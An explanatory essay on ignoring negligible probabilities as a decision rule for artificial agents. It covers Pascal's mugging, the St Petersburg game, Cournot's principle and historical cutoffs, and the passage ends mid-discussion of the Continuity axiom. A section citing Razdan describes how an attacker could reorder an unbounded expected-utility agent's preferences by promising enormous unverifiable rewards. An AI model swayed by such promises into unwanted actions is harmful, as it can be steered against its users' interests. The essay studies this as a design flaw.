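# Ignoring negligible probabilities as a decision rule for artificial agents

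## The rule and the problem it is meant to solve

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will bring about. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. This works well for ordinary risks, but it gives odd results when an extremely unlikely outcome would be enormously good or bad, because a large enough value can make up for any nonzero probability, however small. One remedy, which dates back to 1714, is to pick a cutoff and treat every probability below it as zero. Philosophers call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting after the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it. A person can follow the rule loosely, but anyone who builds it into an artificial agent has to specify it exactly, and the exact versions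 differ considerably.

### Expected utility

A prospect is an option together with its possible outcomes and their probabilities. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. A state is a way the world might be that determines the outcome of each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelet. The two possible states are that the egg is fresh and that it is rotten. Cracking it gives a large omelet if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Leaving it out gives a small omelet either way.

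Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. Suppose the cook puts the large omelet at 10, the small one at 8 and the ruined one at 0, and gives the egg a 5% chance of being rotten. Cracking it is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, which beats a certain 8. If the chance of a rotten egg were 25%, cracking it would be worth only 7.5. The general formula, as Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets it out, is

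EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o of a prospect X, p(o) is the probability of each and u(o) its utility. Under expected utility theory, X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as high as EU(Y).

One argument for obeying this formula is that, over many repetitions, the average gain per trial is overwhelmingly likely to come close to the expected value. The argument is weakest where probabilities are tiny. If a gamble pays off once in 10¹⁶ plays, an agent needs roughly that many plays before its average gain settles near the expected value, and no agent gets that many. Kosonen illustrates the problem with a story in which Satan offers humanity up to 20 million gambles in a row. Each loss means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, and the chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex. The prize is so large that accepting every time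 maximizes expected utility, but refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better.

The other argument rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. Under one of these axioms, independence, an agent that prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. An agent that follows the cutoff rule departs from expected utility, so it must violate at least one of the four axioms.

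### Pascal's mugging

The best-known problem case is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named in a 2007 blog post. In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue with numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal values outcomes by the number of happy days of life they contain, with no upper limit. One such day is worth 1 util to him, as are the ten livres in his wallet. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

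Pascal gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 util, the same as the value of the wallet. The mugger instead offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal then expects to gain 100 utils by giving up 1, so he hands over the wallet.

The argument does not depend on the particular probability Pascal gives. If his probability is p and the wallet is worth c, any promise worth more than c/p gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it. Had he answered 10⁻³⁰, the mugger would have needed to promise a little more than 10³⁰ days, which is just as easy to do.

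The mugger could never win if the probability of a promise always fell faster than its size grew. Pascal uses this defense early in the dialogue, when he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why a reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction cannot count on it. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that gives each hypothesis a probability according to the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and some very short programs produce very large numbers. In Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. Each extra arrow barely lengthens the program. So when Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people unless he gets five dollars, the threat is not nearly improbable enough to offset the number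 of lives at stake.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested fixing this by penalizing the probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly rests with one person, since few people can be in that position. Kosonen answers that the penalty has less force when the mugger promises to prolong the victim's own life, because having that much control over one's own future is less surprising than having it over many strangers.

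### The St Petersburg game

Pascal's mugging turns on a stranger's word. The same trouble arises with nothing more than a fair coin. In the standard version of the game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes, a player flips the coin until it first lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8. The expected value is

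(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected winnings, and the game has no maximum length, so the expected winnings are infinite. An agent that maximizes expected money would therefore pay any finite price to play, even though it would win more than $20 only one time in sixteen.

The traditional reply is that each extra dollar is worth less the more money one has, so the game has a finite expected *utility*. That works for dollars, but the puzzle returns if the prizes are something the agent never tires of, perhaps days of life, or if they come in units of utility. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that as long as utility has no upper bound, one can always design prizes that grow fast enough to make the expected utility infinite again.

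### Fanaticism, and why a literal-minded agent is exposed

Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism, the view that for any probability p above zero and any finite good u, there is some larger good U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. A mirror-image version covers harms. Expected utility with no upper bound implies fanaticism, because U only has to exceed u/p. The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with charities. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is better than saving one person for certain, since it saves ten in expectation, and most people can accept that. By the same calculation, a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people is also better than saving one for certain.

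Some philosophers accept fanaticism and have serious arguments for it, but it has unpleasant practical consequences in a machine. A person who meets Pascal's mugger refuses to pay, whatever theory of rationality they profess. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that really did choose by fanatical calculation would have no way, outside its code, to recognize that the answer was silly. Even without a mugger, unless the tiny probabilities of vast stakes happened to cancel exactly between its options, the slight differences that remained would determine everything it did, and likely consequences would hardly count.

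Vipul Razdan's preprint treats the matter as a security flaw. Take an action X that the agent would rather avoid, with a utility U(X) below zero. An attacker promises a reward R if the agent does X, and the agent gives probability p to the promise. The expected utility of doing X becomes, in the formula of Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*,

p × U(R) + U(X)

and the attacker can always make this positive by naming a larger R. If X costs the agent 1,000 utils and p is one in a trillion, any promise above 10¹⁵ utils will do. The attacker never has to deliver. Razdan concludes that an outsider could reorder such an agent's preferences at will, without touching its code. This is a derivation on paper, with no experiment on a running system behind it, and it applies to an agent only so far as the agent actually computes this sum and puts no limit on its utilities.

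### Where the cutoff rule came from

The simplest version of the rule is called naive discounting. The agent sets a cutoff t, ignores every outcome whose own probability is below t, and maximizes expected utility over the remaining outcomes.

Nicolaus Bernoulli came to the idea through an early form of the St Petersburg game, which he sent to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. The player throws a die until a six comes up, and the prize doubles with each throw. The usual algebra gives this game a value of *minus* one quarter of a coin, though the player cannot lose. In a letter of February 1714, translated by Richard Pulskamp in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Bernoulli concluded that the fair price of a gamble is not always its expected value. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and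 counted for nulls", however much they might pay. Montmort was unwilling to abandon the principle that the fair price is the expected value.

In 1728, Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, replaced the die with a coin and offered a different solution. He thought that sums beyond some 17 million coins bring no further pleasure, and on that assumption the game is worth 13 coins. Bernoulli objected that people of good sense would refuse to pay even 20 coins to play because they regard winning more than 20 as impossible, not because of anything to do with the pleasures of enormous wealth.

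He then put a number on it. In Cramer's version the prizes run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half those of the modern game. The chance of winning 32 coins or more is 1/32. So a person who treats that as impossible treats any probability of 1/32 or less as zero, and the game is worth

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + (1/16 × 8) = 2 coins.

This sum leaves out the prize of 16 coins because its probability is also exactly 1/32, even though the person in the story thinks any prize under 20 quite possible. When Bernoulli repeated the argument in 1732, he included that prize and calculated a value of two and a half coins. He admitted that no one can fix the point at which a probability becomes zero, and that there is no more reason to treat 1/100 as zero than 1/99. Cramer took up this point, saying that he could at least ask himself how much money would be enough for him, but could never say when a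 probability becomes zero.

Two philosophers have since revived the rule for different purposes. Nicholas Smith wanted to deal with the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses of 2ⁿ/n dollars. The game has no expected value, because its terms add up to a different total depending on the order in which one adds them. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) argued that rationality does not *require* anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability, and he built a method called truncation on that permission. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argued that we *should* reduce very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities, and proposed a number for the cutoff. His reason is that people who maximize expected utility in such cases will "needlessly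 end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". Monton is using the long-run argument, which is usually given in support of maximizing expected utility, to argue against it. The difference between the two views matters to a designer, because an agent without a cutoff may be perfectly rational if Smith is right but is choosing badly if Monton is.

### What the rule achieves

Suppose Pascal ignores any probability below one in a trillion, 10⁻¹². His probability that the mugger will pay is 10⁻¹⁶, so he counts it as zero. Handing over the wallet is then worth −1 util, however many happy days the mugger promises.

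Ignoring outcomes with a probability below a threshold t gives the St Petersburg game a finite price because only finitely many outcomes remain. Probabilities sum to one, so in any game at most 1/t outcomes can have a probability of t or more. In the standard St Petersburg game, each remaining outcome adds one dollar to the price.

| Cutoff | Last flip that still counts | Price of the game |
|---|---|---|
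| 1 in 32 | 5th | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9th | $9 |
| 1 in a million | 19th | $19 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 49th | $49 |

The Pasadena game also has a finite expected value, about 72 cents with a cutoff of one in a million, and the order in which the terms are added no longer affects it.

The finite price can still be unreasonable. If the prize quadruples with each flip instead of doubling, an agent with the same one-in-a-million cutoff will pay just over a million dollars for a game that returns $64 or less seven times out of eight. The cutoff also protects the agent from the mugger only while its probability for the promise stays below the cutoff, although Razdan writes that an agent with a cutoff cannot be exploited by such promises. If one good trick raises Pascal's probability to 10⁻¹¹, the mugger needs to promise only a little more than 10¹¹ happy days. Above the cutoff the agent is as fanatical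 as before, and only a ceiling on utility itself would limit how much a larger promise could sway it.

### What a designer still has to decide

The simple rule has one explicit parameter, the threshold t. If t is too low, the muggings continue, and if it is too high, the agent stops guarding against accidents that a careful person would insure against.

A designer also has to specify which probabilities the agent compares with the cutoff t. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random between −1 and some large N. If N is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes. The player wins $498.50 on average and can lose at most $1, but with a cutoff of 1 in 500, the agent ignores every outcome and has nothing left to add up. Under a coarser partition, which groups outcomes together, "the player wins something" has a probability of 99.8%. Razdan reports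 that Smith's version avoids this problem because its cutoff can never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. Other versions discard states, or slices of probability at the two ends of the range of outcomes.

The four prizes Bernoulli kept in his sum have a total probability of 15/16. He left out the other 1/16, which amounts to giving it a utility of zero. Scaling the four probabilities up so that they total one gives 2.13 coins instead of 2. That difference is small, but leaving out probability can also change how options rank. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 100 to every utility should not change any choice. However, it raises the calculated expected utility of an option that has lost a tenth of its probability by only 90, and that of an option that has lost none by the full 100, so their ranking can flip.

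Finally, the rule must specify how much of the agent's activity the cutoff covers. Suppose each act carries a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, and the cutoff is one in a million. If the agent applies the cutoff to each act separately, it will always ignore the danger, even though the chance of at least one disaster over ten million acts is about 63%. A designer could instead apply the cutoff to whole plans, to the agent's working life, or to everything that all copies of the agent do, and the same t would produce different behavior in each case. Razdan leaves sequences of decisions to future work, although agents in use almost always make decisions in sequence.

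## Treating very improbable events as practically impossible

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli told Montmort that very improbable cases should count for nothing. A similar idea had just entered probability theory through a posthumous book by his uncle Jacob. It is now called Cournot's principle, the claim that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Several founders of modern probability theory accepted this principle. Because it is about what to predict, and an agent also has to decide what to do, their acceptance gives the cutoff rule less support than it seems to.

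### From moral certainty to Cournot's principle

In *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), Jacob Bernoulli called a thing morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is only as large as that difference. If 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, then something with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible. Since complete certainty is rarely available, Bernoulli argued, "necessity and use" require people to treat the morally certain as absolutely certain. He suggested that magistrates fix the threshold for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges would have a constant standard and could not favor one side.

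Bernoulli also needed the idea of moral certainty for his mathematics. He proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. To estimate a probability from an observed frequency, one has to treat "very probably close" as "close", and moral certainty justified that step.

In 1843, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot went further, using the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip. Mathematically the cone could stay up, but the probability is so small that Cournot called it physically impossible. The statistician Glenn Shafer, who describes this example in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (2006), explains that Cournot then made what may have been a new claim, that probability theory tells us something about the world only because we treat such events as impossible. Paul Lévy argued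 for this most clearly in the 1920s. Émile Borel later called the principle "the only law of chance", or "The Single Law of Chance" in the English of *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), and proposed cutoffs for it on several scales. Maurice Fréchet named it after Cournot in 1949.

Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book, which set out the standard axioms of probability, has a two-page section on how the theory relates to experience. Vovk (2026) examines that section's two principles in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. Under Principle A, one can be practically certain that over many repetitions an event's frequency will differ only slightly from its probability. Under Principle B, which is Cournot's principle, one can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not occur on a single trial.

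Principle A seems to follow from Principle B. If an event with probability p occurs m times in n independent trials, then for any margin ε,

P(|m/n − p| > ε) ≤ 1/(4nε²)

For 100 million tosses of a fair coin and a margin of one percentage point, the right-hand side is 1 in 40,000. If we treat the whole series as one trial and apply Principle B to the event of a larger deviation, we get Principle A. Vovk thinks Kolmogorov stated Principle A separately because it gives a way of measuring probabilities.

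### Why probability theory needs such a principle

The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives every sequence of heads and tails some positive probability, including a thousand heads in a row. No sequence of tosses can therefore strictly contradict it, whereas an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse on Tuesday is wrong if none occurs. Restating the hypothesis in terms of frequencies does not help, since it is still only very probable that about half the tosses will land heads.

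Under Cournot's principle, an observation can count against a probability model. For example, before tossing a coin 1,000 times, a tester chooses the event of getting more than 600 heads, which has a probability of less than one in a billion if the coin is fair. If that event happens, the tester concludes that the coin is not fair. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) states the principle in this form, that a model must be wrong if an event chosen beforehand has effectively zero probability under it and happens anyway. Shafer connects this with Karl Popper's view that scientific theories make contact with reality by being open to refutation.

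Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated bounds on the ratio of Jupiter's mass to the Sun's and said that one could bet a million to one on them. Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, recounts that five years after Laplace's death, the astronomer George Airy showed that the true ratio lay well outside the bounds. The sensible conclusion was that something was wrong with Laplace's model, data or calculations, rather than that a million-to-one accident had occurred.

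Not everyone accepts the principle. The English logician John Venn called it "a common mistake" to assume that a very unlikely thing will not happen at all. More recently, Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms called Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy" (quoted in Shafer 2024, *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*). They are right that improbable events are possible. Fréchet distinguished a weak form of the principle that is consistent with this, on which very improbable events happen very rarely over repeated trials. But a scientist who estimates a probability from one body of data still has to assume that these data are not among the rare exceptions. That assumption is about a single case, which makes it the strong form of the principle, and it is hard to see how anyone could do statistics without something like it.

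### Why the event must be chosen in advance

In a lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If any event with a probability below one in 100,000 is practically impossible, then it is practically impossible for any given ticket to win, yet one of them will. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, and Shafer reports that many regard it as a decisive objection to Cournot's principle.

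The words "in advance" largely answer it. A person who names ticket 417,203 before the draw can reasonably predict that it will lose, and has grounds to suspect fraud if it wins. After the draw, anyone can point out that the winning ticket had a one in a million chance, but that is not evidence of fraud. Similarly, each sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, and some sequence has to occur. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) points out that a literal application of the principle could rule out every possible history.

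French statisticians of Cournot's day compared the ratio of boys to girls at birth by legitimacy, season, birth order and other factors. Cournot pointed out that a reader who saw only one striking difference could not know how many comparisons had been made, and so could not judge whether the difference was due to chance. Statisticians now call such selective reporting p-hacking.

Naming the event in advance is not enough. Before the draw, a forecaster could write out a million predictions, one for each ticket, and one of them would come true. Kolmogorov remarks that if two statements are each practically certain, so is their conjunction, though slightly less so. He adds that when a very large number of statements are each practically certain, nothing follows about whether all of them are true. Shafer's remedy is to allow only a limited number of simple predictions. His example is an old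 French lottery that drew five numbers from 90, which gives 43,949,268 possible results. The government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five. That seems safe for a single player, but if a million people each guessed at random, the chance that at least one of them would be right is about 2%.

Naive discounting breaks this restriction because it treats every improbable outcome as impossible at once, rather than picking out one event and predicting that it will not happen. In the million-ticket lottery with a cutoff of one in 100,000, it removes every possible winner, just as it removed every outcome in Pruss's game. Cournot's principle does not justify removing them all.

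### The betting version

Shafer and the mathematician Vladimir Vovk have restated Cournot's principle in terms of gambling. A bettor starts with a fixed stake, bets at the odds a forecaster offers, and never risks more than the stake and its winnings. In their version, no such strategy will multiply the stake by a large factor.

Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the two versions are equivalent when the bettor can buy any bet at its expected value. If a strategy can never put the bettor into debt, the probability that it will ever multiply the stake by 1/ε is at most ε. Conversely, for any event with probability ε or less, there is a strategy that multiplies the stake by at least 1/ε if the event happens. Suppose someone bets a dollar on heads with a fair coin and keeps betting the whole amount on heads. After 20 heads in a row the bettor has $1,048,576, and the chance of such a run is 1 in 1,048,576.

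The lottery is less puzzling when treated as a bet. Suppose there are a million tickets and the prize is $1 million, so that a fair ticket costs $1. A bettor who spends the dollar on ticket 417,203 and wins has multiplied it a millionfold, and has strong evidence that the draw was not fair. If the bettor instead divides the dollar equally among all the tickets, they are sure to hold a share of the winner, but they get back exactly one dollar. They can't profit from knowing only that *some* improbable ticket will win. Because the bettor has to bet before seeing the result, the rules of the game now include the requirement to single out the event in advance.

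This version also works where no complete probability distribution exists, since the forecaster needs only to offer some bets. In a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*, Shafer adds a restriction. If a forecaster has consistently withstood certain betting strategies, one may predict that it will withstand a similar one. That makes the principle a kind of induction from past performance, so it offers little help with a mugger whose promises have no track record. Shafer says only that the multiple needed to discredit a forecaster depends partly on the reputation of the people involved, so the betting version does not supply a natural cutoff either.

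The bets are also imaginary. The tester always starts with one unit, whether the forecasts are about rainfall or reactor failures, and the score does not depend on how a wrong forecast would affect people.

### From prediction to choice

Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million and is offered one cent for it. The holder can predict with great confidence that the ticket will lose and still think a cent is too little, because the ticket has an expected value of one dollar. If that prediction were a reason to ignore the possibility of winning, the holder should take the cent and should see no advantage in having ten tickets instead of one.

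The mistake is more serious for an agent that takes on risks. If a company treats each ticket's win as impossible, it will see a certain one-cent profit in selling, for one cent, a promise to pay $1 million if that ticket wins. Once it has sold a promise on every ticket, it has collected $10,000 and is certain to owe $1 million. Kolmogorov's remark would keep the company from concluding that no ticket will win, but it would not prevent the loss, because the company can make each sale without combining its beliefs about the tickets.

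In 1840 the French physician Jules Gavarret proposed that doctors accept a therapeutic finding without dispute once its probability reached about 99.5%, which leaves roughly a 1 in 200 chance of error. That may be enough to justify giving a harmless remedy, but a surgeon might want far more certainty before performing an operation that would kill healthy patients if the finding were false. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so a standard for accepting findings cannot by itself settle whether to operate. Statisticians draw a version of this distinction between evidence and decisions, with Ronald Fisher writing about the former and Jerzy Neyman about the latter. Shafer notes that teaching often blurs the two.

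There is still a serious case for acting on practical certainty. Bernoulli meant his art of conjecturing to guide "our judgments and actions". A judge in his example who convicts at a probability of 999/1000 sends people to prison while ignoring a real chance that they are innocent, and no court could operate otherwise. Andrei Markov made the point generally in his textbook, writing that in practical questions we are "forced" to regard events of small probability as impossible (quoted in Shafer and Vovk 2018, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*).

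Lévy's view allows a stronger argument. If probabilities connect with the world only through events that we treat as impossible, then giving an unrepeatable event a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ amounts to predicting that it will not happen. No observation of that event could show that 10⁻²⁰ would have been a better figure, yet Pascal's decision about his wallet depends entirely on such differences. On this view, he is multiplying an enormous utility by a number with no empirical content, and he would do better to act on the prediction.

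I find none of this sufficient for a general cutoff.

 

The judge's case supports a convention for reaching verdicts, which Bernoulli treats as a concession to necessity. In the axiom just before it, he says people should proportion their confidence to the degree of certainty and not consider the more probable alternative absolutely certain. A legislature would presumably choose 999/1000 over 99/100 because wrongful convictions are terrible, which makes the threshold depend on the stakes.

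The argument from Lévy's view fails when a tiny probability is derived from ordinary ones. The chance of 20 heads in a row has as much empirical content as the fairness and independence of the tosses, which anyone can test. The same is true of a well-run lottery, where ten tickets are better than one. The argument still has some force against the mugger, because Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is a guess without evidence. But a rule based on knowledge would address that problem better than a rule based on the size of the probability.

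Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, agreed that one should act as if a very improbable event will not happen. He thought this followed from the definition of probability and needed no extra principle. If a probability is a price at which a person would bet, a one-in-a-million chance of a dollar is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent, which is negligible. The same chance of a billion dollars is worth $1,000. Acting as if the event will not happen is reasonable in the first bet because both the probability and the prize are small.

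Lowering the cutoff as the stakes rise can return the agent to comparing expected values. Suppose the agent ignores a possible gain U, with probability p, only when p < c/U, where c is the value of what it would have to give up. This is the same condition as pU < c. Pascal's wallet is worth 1 util and the mugger promises 10¹⁸, so the cutoff is 10⁻¹⁸. Pascal assigns the promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is above the cutoff, so he hands over the wallet. If the cutoff fell more slowly but still approached zero, the mugger would only need to promise more.

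The designer can stop the mugger by setting a floor below which the cutoff never falls, but once the cutoff reaches the floor, the agent again ignores the stakes. Cournot's principle cannot justify that, because it is about predictions, which have no stakes. The justification has to come from a claim about rational choice, such as Monton's long-run argument.

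## Proposed cutoffs and what happens at the boundary

A designer who wants an agent to ignore tiny probabilities has to give it a cutoff. Since the eighteenth century, people have proposed cutoffs from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 10⁵⁰. Some come from observing which risks people ignore, one comes from dividing up an allowance for accidents, and others were simply chosen. With any of these cutoffs, an agent behaves strangely on both sides of the boundary.

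### Numbers taken from behavior

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon based his cutoff on the fear of death, because he thought the possibility of death affects people more than any other. His mortality tables put the odds that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours at 10,189 to 1. In his 1777 essay, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he argued that a healthy man of that age does not fear dying today, although the chance is about 1 in 10,000, so no other hope or fear of equal or lower probability should move him. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of ten thousand blanks and one prize should therefore have no hope of winning. If the man kept buying a ticket every day, Buffon would have bet him at even odds that he would die before he won.

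The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, a cousin of Nicolaus, replied in 1762 that the tables include people who are already ill, and that the sick do fear death. He thought the principle implied a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted that a healthy man's chance of dying might be a little under 1 in 10,000, but he saw no need for a tenfold change and said it would not affect his main conclusions. He was right about the St Petersburg game, where the change raises the price only from $13 to $16. But an agent deciding whether to guard against a 1 in 50,000 chance of fire would ignore the risk under Buffon's cutoff and not under Bernoulli's.

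The Marquis de Condorcet proposed a cutoff of 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's, and Condorcet thought that nobody worried about this difference. This is weaker evidence than Buffon's, because someone who ignores a small addition to a risk he already runs might still care about a risk of that size on its own.

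The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, accepted Buffon's observation but not his conclusion, because "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a lottery that picks one person in ten thousand to die immediately, and doubted that the ticket holders would feel at ease. Buffon had noticed that a man who receives a friend's money for safekeeping writes a note about it the same day, as if he might die that night. Buffon attributed this to honesty toward the friend. But the note protects the friend only because the man might die suddenly, so the man is acting on the probability that Buffon wanted to count as zero. People may stay calm about the daily risk of death mainly because there is nothing easy they can do about it.

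Seat belts raise the same difficulty. A seat belt is very unlikely to save someone's life on a single trip, yet sensible people still wear one. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats the habit as a way of reducing a person's overall risk, which is much larger. On that reading, wearing a seat belt doesn't show that people take one-in-a-million chances seriously, and Buffon's example of the calm 56-year-old doesn't show that they ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk, because his risk recurs every day.

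Émile Borel, whom Barrington lists with Buffon and Condorcet among the supporters of discounting, called a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. A lower cutoff makes sense at larger scales because more people are exposed to the risk. If each of eight billion people runs a one-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 of them will suffer the harm. An AI system with millions of copies in use would presumably need a cutoff closer to Borel's figure for the Earth than to his figure for a single human being.

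### A number taken from a budget

Aircraft designers work to a limit of one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour for each failure that could destroy an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the limit to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so all such faults together could have a probability of 10⁻⁷. Checking that total would have meant analyzing every possible catastrophic failure, which was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

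10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

*AMJ 25.1309*, the European authorities' guidance, says the figure of 100 was "arbitrary" in origin. Assuming 1,000 failures instead would have made the limit 10⁻¹⁰. So even the actual limit, which is by far the best justified of the proposed cutoffs, was partly an arbitrary choice.

The aviation limit also differs from a cutoff because engineers must identify a possible failure and judge its severity before applying the limit, whereas an agent with a cutoff ignores any possibility below it. The limit is 10⁻⁵ for a major failure, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. It falls no further for worse catastrophes, since "catastrophic" covers anything from two deaths upward. Even a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead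 to a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 per day is about 4 in a million per hour. US rules for cleaning up contaminated land start from an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Spread evenly over 70 years, that is less than 2 in a trillion per hour. A setting such as t = 10⁻⁶ therefore has no definite meaning until the designer specifies a period.

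### Numbers that people simply choose

Bradley Monton's cutoff is 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the chance that a fair coin will land tails 50 or 51 times in a row. According to Kosonen, he regards the cutoff as subjective within reason, with no single correct value for everybody. His figure is only just high enough to exclude the mugger's offer in Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, where Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger keeping his promise. If Pascal thought this six times as likely, the probability would be above the cutoff.

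The old actuarial treatise *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* dismisses Buffon's and Condorcet's fractions as arbitrary, though it allows that each man might find it useful to work out what risk his own temperament lets him disregard. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, thought that theory would seldom give a good reason to prefer a cutoff of 10⁻⁵ to one of 10⁻¹⁰. He did not see this as an objection to ignoring small probabilities, because he thought it was a mistake to take small differences between them so seriously. That is a reasonable attitude for a person, who can ignore such differences near any cutoff. A program with a fixed cutoff can't do this, because a tiny difference at the cutoff can determine whether it ignores a probability.

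### Either side of the line

If an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million and a prize is worth a billion utils, the agent values a chance of exactly one in a million at 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 utils and any smaller chance at nothing. In general, the value drops by t × U at the cutoff, where t is the cutoff probability and U is the utility of the prize. The drop can be as large as one likes because U can be.

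An agent with a probability cutoff is still fanatical about probabilities above it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) observe in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that with a cutoff of 0.00001 and no limit on utility, any sure good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some sufficiently larger good. A bet at 0.000011 seems no more sensible than a bet at 0.00001, and they see no way to place the cutoff so that it excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

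Under what Beckstead and Thomas call *threshold timidity*, a prize with a probability below the cutoff is never better than one with a probability above it, however much larger the less probable prize is and however close the two probabilities are. In their example, an agent can choose to create 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the cutoff, or a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher, and it does not consider the first option any better. Beckstead and Thomas derive this from tail discounting, which ignores a slice of probability at each end of the range of outcomes, but Kosonen points out that it affects probability discounting generally.

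The result is worse for harms. Suppose one plan has a 0.99-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and another has a 1.01-in-a-million chance of killing one person. If the plans are otherwise equal, an agent with a cutoff of one in a million chooses the plan that might kill a million. When it designs its own plans, such an agent also has no incentive to reduce a danger below 0.99 in a million, because it treats a reduction from 1.01 to 0.99 as removing the danger entirely.

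This assumes that the agent knows its probabilities to two decimal places. Because aviation risk calculations are uncertain, the Federal Aviation Administration lets a result miss the one-in-a-billion limit by a factor of three, sometimes more, and people judge the doubtful cases. Code that only tests whether a probability is below the cutoff makes no such allowance, so a small error in the estimate can change which plan the agent carries out.

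### The Continuity money pump

The jump at the cutoff breaks one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory. Write XpZ for a prospect that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

XpZ is better than Y, and Y is better than XqZ.

If X is better than Y, then X with a small enough risk of getting Z instead should still be better than Y.

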